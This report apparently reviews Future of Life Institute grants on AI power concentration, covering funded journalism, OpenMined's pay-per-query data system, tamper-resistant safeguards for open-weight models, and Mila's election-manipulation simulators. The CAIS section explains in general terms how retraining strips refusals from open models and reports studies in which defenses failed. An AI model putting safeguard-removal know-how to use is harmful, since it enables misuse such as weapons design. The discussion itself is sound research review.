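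The public may also already be paying for data center expansion. US utilities won approval for about $29 billion in rate increases in the first half of 2025, up from $12 billion a year earlier, though data centers are only one of the causes. Harvard researchers Ari Peskoe and Eliza Martin reviewed almost 50 regulatory proceedings to show how the cost of serving data centers can shift to other customers.

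This is useful reporting on how large companies can pass their risks to everyone else. Hsu collects other people's estimates and doesn't try to measure how much power the companies have gained. The evidence that AI is overrated, such as a finding that 95% of companies got no return from their pilot programs, dates from 2025 and is of little use for judging the systems of late 2026.

### Whether FLI influences the journalism

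FLI has strong views on the subject these newsrooms cover. In a 2025 statement with more than 134,000 signatures, FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and strong public support. According to FLI's newsletter, it has set up an AI litigation hub and filed a brief in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. FLI also has a connection to Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI. In FLI's March 2025 recommendations to the White House, Van Beek (2025) wrote that Musk paid for FLI's first research grants and was still an external adviser.

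The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had revenue of $3.5 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. FLI's grant equals about 9% of that revenue and nearly half of what foundations gave the Bulletin that year. Because FLI renews its grants year by year, an editor who hopes for a second year of funding has a reason to avoid annoying FLI, even if it never asks for anything.

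The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists a page on editorial independence in *What's new at the Bulletin*. FLI doesn't mention any editorial safeguard in its grant notices for the Bulletin or CalMatters. In a later notice, *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026), FLI says it has no editorial control over the reporting funded by its $487,000 grant to a project on Big Tech and governments. The same terms may well apply to the earlier grants, but FLI should say so.

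Even with that promise, a funder influences coverage by choosing the subject. FLI's summary of the CalMatters project mentions only lobbying by AI companies. FLI and other advocacy groups also try to shape AI laws, so a tracker that left them out could be accurate and still give a lopsided picture.

Hsu's article is some evidence that FLI doesn't dictate conclusions. FLI's call discouraged proposals that dismiss rapid progress in AI, yet the article says that marketing hype has "vastly overrated" the technology. It also names Musk's xAI among the companies rushing to install gas turbines for their data centers. But criticism of AI companies still mostly suits FLI. Stronger evidence would be one of these newsrooms using FLI's money to investigate FLI's own lobbying or to argue against its proposed ban.

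## Funded projects that build tools, and four grants with little published detail

Three of the remaining FLI grants fund technology. OpenMined wants AI companies to pay for the data behind their answers, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wants open-weight models that are harder to misuse, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, simulates online manipulation to test defenses against it.

### OpenMined's alternative to copying

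OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops software for learning from data without taking possession of it. FLI's grant notice, *OpenMined Foundation* (2025), lists Andrew Trask as the lead and describes a proof of concept for federated infrastructure, in which data owners answer queries locally instead of handing over copies of their data. The owners would receive a payment for each query.

OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* (2026) explains how publishers lose control when an AI company trains on their work. The company needs a full copy, and the publisher can't see what happens to it afterward. Training then blends that copy into the model's weights along with millions of other texts. Even a model that repeats a paragraph word for word has no record of who wrote it. The publisher can't permit summaries while forbidding competing articles, and it can't charge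 by use because nobody can count the uses.

OpenMined calls its alternative attribution-based control. OpenMined's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI Through Attribution-Based Control* says this requires that data owners control which AI predictions their data support and that users control which sources contribute to the predictions they receive.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects, and a medical journal has joined OpenMined's network. The journal has already installed a program called Syft Space on its own servers to index its articles. The program turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The journal has also set its prices and rules and listed itself in SyftHub, a directory of sources that doesn't hold their contents.

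The doctor picks the journal and two other sources. OpenMined's *Protocol for Collective Intelligence* describes how SyftHub sends the question to all three at once and each processes it on its own equipment. The journal's server checks who is asking and whether they have reached their query limit, and the journal can require a staff member to approve the request. The server then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A second set of rules determines what it sends back, which could be a paragraph, a whole article or an answer an AI model writes from the passages. Finally, another model combines the three replies and cites a source for each claim.

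According to OpenMined's developer guide *Accounting & Pricing*, the system reserves the price, for example $0.01 for a search, from the user's balance when the question arrives. It takes the money if the server returns a valid response and releases it otherwise.

OpenMined says that content never leaves the publisher's infrastructure. That can be true of the archive as a whole, but the replies to queries do leave. Recipients can store a paragraph and reuse it without paying again, and an AI company that asked enough questions could collect much of the archive. Query limits would slow this down, as would sending AI-written answers instead of the original text, but a publisher that wants to be quoted still has to release the passages it wants people to quote.

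Text can also reach an outside company through the model that writes the replies. Syft Space works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the sample code in the payment guide uses OpenAI's. A newspaper using an OpenAI model would send its passages to OpenAI and pay for the processing. It could avoid both by running an open-weight model on its own machines, which Syft Space also allows.

### Bargaining power or another way to get paid

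Publishers already have several ways to charge AI companies. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes four of them from a guide by Prebid, an organization that makes advertising software.

| Arrangement | What the AI company pays for | Main weakness for publishers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay per access | Each page its crawler fetches | It can save the page and reuse it for free |
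| Pay per use | Each permitted use, such as a summary | The publisher may depend on the buyer's count |
| Revenue share | A share of its own revenue | The AI company measures each publisher's contribution |
| Direct deal | Whatever the contract covers | Mostly available to the largest publishers |
| OpenMined's system | Each query the publisher answers | The buyer can save the reply |

Large companies run some of these schemes. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, lets publishers charge crawlers from $0.001 a page. Its newer Pay Per Use service relies on buyers to report their use of content, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026). In September, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported that Google had been expanding a licensing program based on the value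 of content. OpenMined's advantage is that the publisher's own server records each use and can refuse the next one.

How much a publisher would earn depends on the number of queries. OpenMined's *for Publishers* gives an example price of 0.05 cents per query for trading bots, so a million queries would bring in $500. At one cent each, they would bring in $10,000. News Corp reportedly gets more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI. To earn $50 million a year at one cent per query, it would have to answer five billion queries a year, or nearly 14 million a day.

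Better metering of information doesn't by itself raise its price. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from the old economic problem that competition pushes the price of a good toward the cost of making one more unit, which for information is almost nothing. Suppose twenty newspapers cover the same election. A chatbot needs only one of their articles to give the result, and each newspaper would rather sell its article for a tenth of a cent than sell nothing. OpenMined's directory could make this worse by making it easier for buyers to compare sources and pick the cheapest.

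Vincent and colleagues therefore want information producers to bargain as a group, through organizations that negotiate payment and limits on use. They list federated data tools among the technologies that could help. An AI company can ignore one newspaper that refuses its terms but would have trouble ignoring all twenty. OpenMined agrees that a publisher negotiating alone "is easy to overlook", and its software lets a trade association run a shared network and recommend terms, which members may adopt or ignore. Voluntary terms are weak because any member can undercut the others, but binding terms could look like price-fixing, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to clarify when antitrust law allows joint bargaining.

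A group also needs something to withhold. AI companies have already trained on much of the public web, and no payment system can undo that. OpenMined cites figures showing that in one quarter of 2025, 13% of requests from AI bots ignored publishers' posted instructions to stay away. It also cites a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which blocking AI crawlers reduced publishers' traffic by 23%. The owners in the strongest position have material that AI companies can't scrape or get elsewhere, such as private medical records or a specialist archive. OpenMined's system would probably just give an ordinary news site another way to get paid.

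It could still reduce concentration among AI developers. A startup that can't afford a $250 million license can pay a cent each time it needs an article. If publishers sold access this way at the same price to everyone, the largest AI companies would lose one of their advantages, though they would keep their chips and money. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* traces many of AI's risks, including concentration of power, to the lack of attribution-based control. That claim is too strong, given how much it costs to train a leading model.

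### What OpenMined has released

OpenMined offers Syft Space and SyftHub, along with tools for programmers connecting other software to them. In *Talk to the World*, OpenMined invites news publishers to join a free beta program with a dashboard, built-in payments and a ChatGPT plugin that gives users access to their content. In its 2026 essay, OpenMined says it is running pilots with news publishers, book publishers and academic institutions. In late November 2026, its home page, *The missing layer for collective intelligence*, listed publishers among the groups its network supports.

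It is harder to tell how well the system works. OpenMined advertises "a mature, open-source reference implementation" to publishers, but a January 2026 copy of its developer guide labels the software that handles queries and pricing as alpha, an early test version. In its essay, OpenMined does not report how many queries or payments the pilots produced, or name any AI company that has agreed to buy through the network. A major AI company paying for something it used to take for free would be much better evidence of bargaining power than a longer list of publishers.

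OpenMined also promises publishers all of the revenue with no intermediary, yet the payments in its developer guide go through an accounting service that OpenMined hosts. This arrangement is still far better than that of ProRata, which OpenMined says takes up to half of publishers' revenue. But OpenMined warns publishers that helpful middlemen tend to become platforms that set the terms, since "Intentions are temporary; structures are not." That warning also applies to OpenMined's own billing service, unless publishers can easily switch to another one.

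### The Center for AI Safety and tamper-resistant safeguards

FLI recommended $500,000 for CAIS to run its own request for proposals. According to FLI, CAIS would solicit research on tamper-resistant safeguards, which are safety measures designed to keep working after users retrain an open-weight model. If the research succeeded, it would remove much of the conflict between spreading control of AI and keeping dangerous abilities from criminals. A developer could publish a powerful model and let people adapt it for almost any purpose, while still blocking uses such as designing a biological weapon.

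Ordinary safeguards often fail to survive further training because of how developers add them. A model first learns from enormous amounts of text, some of it dangerous. Late in training, the developer teaches it to refuse harmful requests, which changes its behavior but leaves most of its knowledge in place. The refusals depend on the same adjustable numbers as everything else the model does, and anyone with the file containing those numbers can keep adjusting them. Even a user with harmless aims can weaken the safeguards by accident, because the new training may not reinforce the refusals.

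FLI says CAIS would build on previous work, which probably includes *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, some of whom worked at CAIS. During training, their method retrains a copy of the model as a misuser might, measures how much of the dangerous ability returns, and adjusts the original so that less returns the next time. A second objective preserves the model's useful abilities. The safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of retraining in the researchers' tests.

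Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) later retested such defenses in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test could make them fail. Developers have to prepare for every attack before release, after which attackers can study the model for as long as they like.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. Their models resisted far more retraining than models with safeguards added after training, and the filtering did no noticeable harm to unrelated abilities. Retraining can easily undo a model's refusals, but it takes much more work to teach a model a subject it never learned. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model has a search engine. Filtering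 also suits biology better than hacking, which relies on ordinary programming skills that developers want their models to have. It would therefore do little about the cyberattack risk that Anthropic saw in GLM-5.3.

None of this seems to have solved the problem in practice, since users can still cheaply remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model. The $500,000 budget is also small for the task. AISF, a separate fund for AI safety research, asked for tamper-resistant models with biosecurity guardrails and planned grants of $350,000 to $600,000 per project. At those rates, CAIS could pay for one project. FLI's summary covers only the plan and doesn't list any researchers CAIS funded.

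Tamper resistance could also concentrate power. Whoever trains the model chooses what it will refuse, and a method that permanently blocks help with weapons might also permanently block criticism of a government. Users can currently retrain a censored open model to discuss forbidden subjects. If nobody can undo the developer's choices, it matters a great deal who makes them, and technical research can't determine who should.

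### Mila's simulated voters

FLI recommended $446,762 for a Mila project led by Maximilian Puelma Touzel. FLI worries that whoever controls manipulative AI, or the platforms where it operates, could have far too much influence on elections. It says Mila will simulate social settings, such as online discussion before an election, to test defenses against manipulation. Testing these defenses by manipulating real voters would be unethical.

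Mila's page on Maximilian Puelma Touzel now lists him as an alumnus and has abstracts for several simulators of this kind. Mila doesn't say there whether FLI's grant paid for any of them, but they closely match the project FLI described.

Each simulated person is a language model instructed to act as someone with a certain background. An early version builds on Concordia, a program that simulates such agents' daily lives, and adds a working server for Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. The agents can interact online, and the researchers repeatedly survey their political positions. In the researchers' example, partisan manipulation of the agents affected the election result.

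Puelma Touzel and colleagues then tried to make the agents more like real users. SandboxSocial, a simulator they presented in August 2025, bases agents and posts on real users' data and lets agents share images as well as text. The researchers also built a dataset called BluePrint from public political discussion on the social network Bluesky, grouping anonymized users with similar behavior into personas. BluePrint covers 12 kinds of action, such as likes and reposts, and the activity that preceded each one. Researchers can use it to test whether an agent correctly predicts what a user did next, and to compare a whole simulated population with the real one. The population comparison matters because agents that seem believable individually may still be too alike.

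These are sensible tests of online behavior, but predicting who will repost an article is very different from predicting who will change their vote. The election example is also weak evidence about real elections because the researchers tailored it to demonstrate the simulator. Small simulations can also produce dramatic results by chance. In a town of 20 simulated voters, for instance, one voter switching sides changes a candidate's share by five percentage points.

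The agents have a more basic problem, which Puelma Touzel and colleagues address in an October 2026 paper. Language models can behave very differently when researchers reword their instructions without changing the meaning. If rewording can change the outcome of a vote, a defense that seems to work may owe its success to the wording of the instructions. The paper proposes a standard called selective robustness, under which agents should ignore such rewording but respond in the expected direction when something relevant changes in their world. The researchers tried giving agents richer background information in a game similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. The effects varied with the kind of background and between the two models tested, so there is no simple fix yet.

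In another paper, Puelma Touzel and colleagues warn that people may use simulators for important decisions before anyone has validated them. They say the field has no agreed way to validate simulators, and they call for shared tests and open data. For now, simulated voters seem most useful for finding possible weaknesses in a defense and choosing what to test on real volunteers. They can't yet provide a reliable estimate of how many votes a campaign would change.

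The abstracts on Mila's page report no results for any defense in the simulated elections, although testing defenses was the purpose of FLI's grant. One possible defense is Veracity, a fact-checking program that Puelma Touzel also worked on. It searches the web for evidence about a claim, scores how likely the claim is to be true, and explains its reasoning.

The choice of platform also limits what the tests can show about concentrated power. Mastodon consists of many independently run servers and normally shows posts in chronological order. On the largest commercial networks, a single company controls the algorithm that determines which posts people see. A defense that stops an outside group from flooding the network with fake accounts might still be useless against an owner who quietly changes the algorithm. FLI is also concerned about owners, so the simulators would need to include one.

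### The four grants without project summaries

FLI recommended another $1,490,096, about a quarter of the program's total, for four organizations without a project summary that clearly belongs to them.

The largest of these grants is $460,096 for the Center for Collective Intelligence Design, with Kathy Peach as the lead. The center is part of Nesta, a British charity that works on innovation.

The Collective Intelligence Project is a research organization that develops ways for large groups to govern AI and other technologies together. Its grant is $400,000. FLI had supported it before the power concentration call with $150,000 for public assemblies on AI governance, according to FLI's *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023). The call's topics also included finding out what the public wants, but FLI doesn't say whether the newer grant continues the assemblies.

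Convergence Analysis, founded by Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson, was recommended for $280,000. Its profile on a donation site, *Convergence Analysis*, describes its main work as basic research on how to reduce existential risk, drawing on fields from philosophy to computer science, but doesn't mention the FLI project.

The last grant is $350,000 for the Peace Research and Education Program, led by Marine Ragnet. FLI's notice, *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025), does not describe the work. If this program is the one reviewing surveillance law, the project without a public summary belongs to Project Libertas instead.
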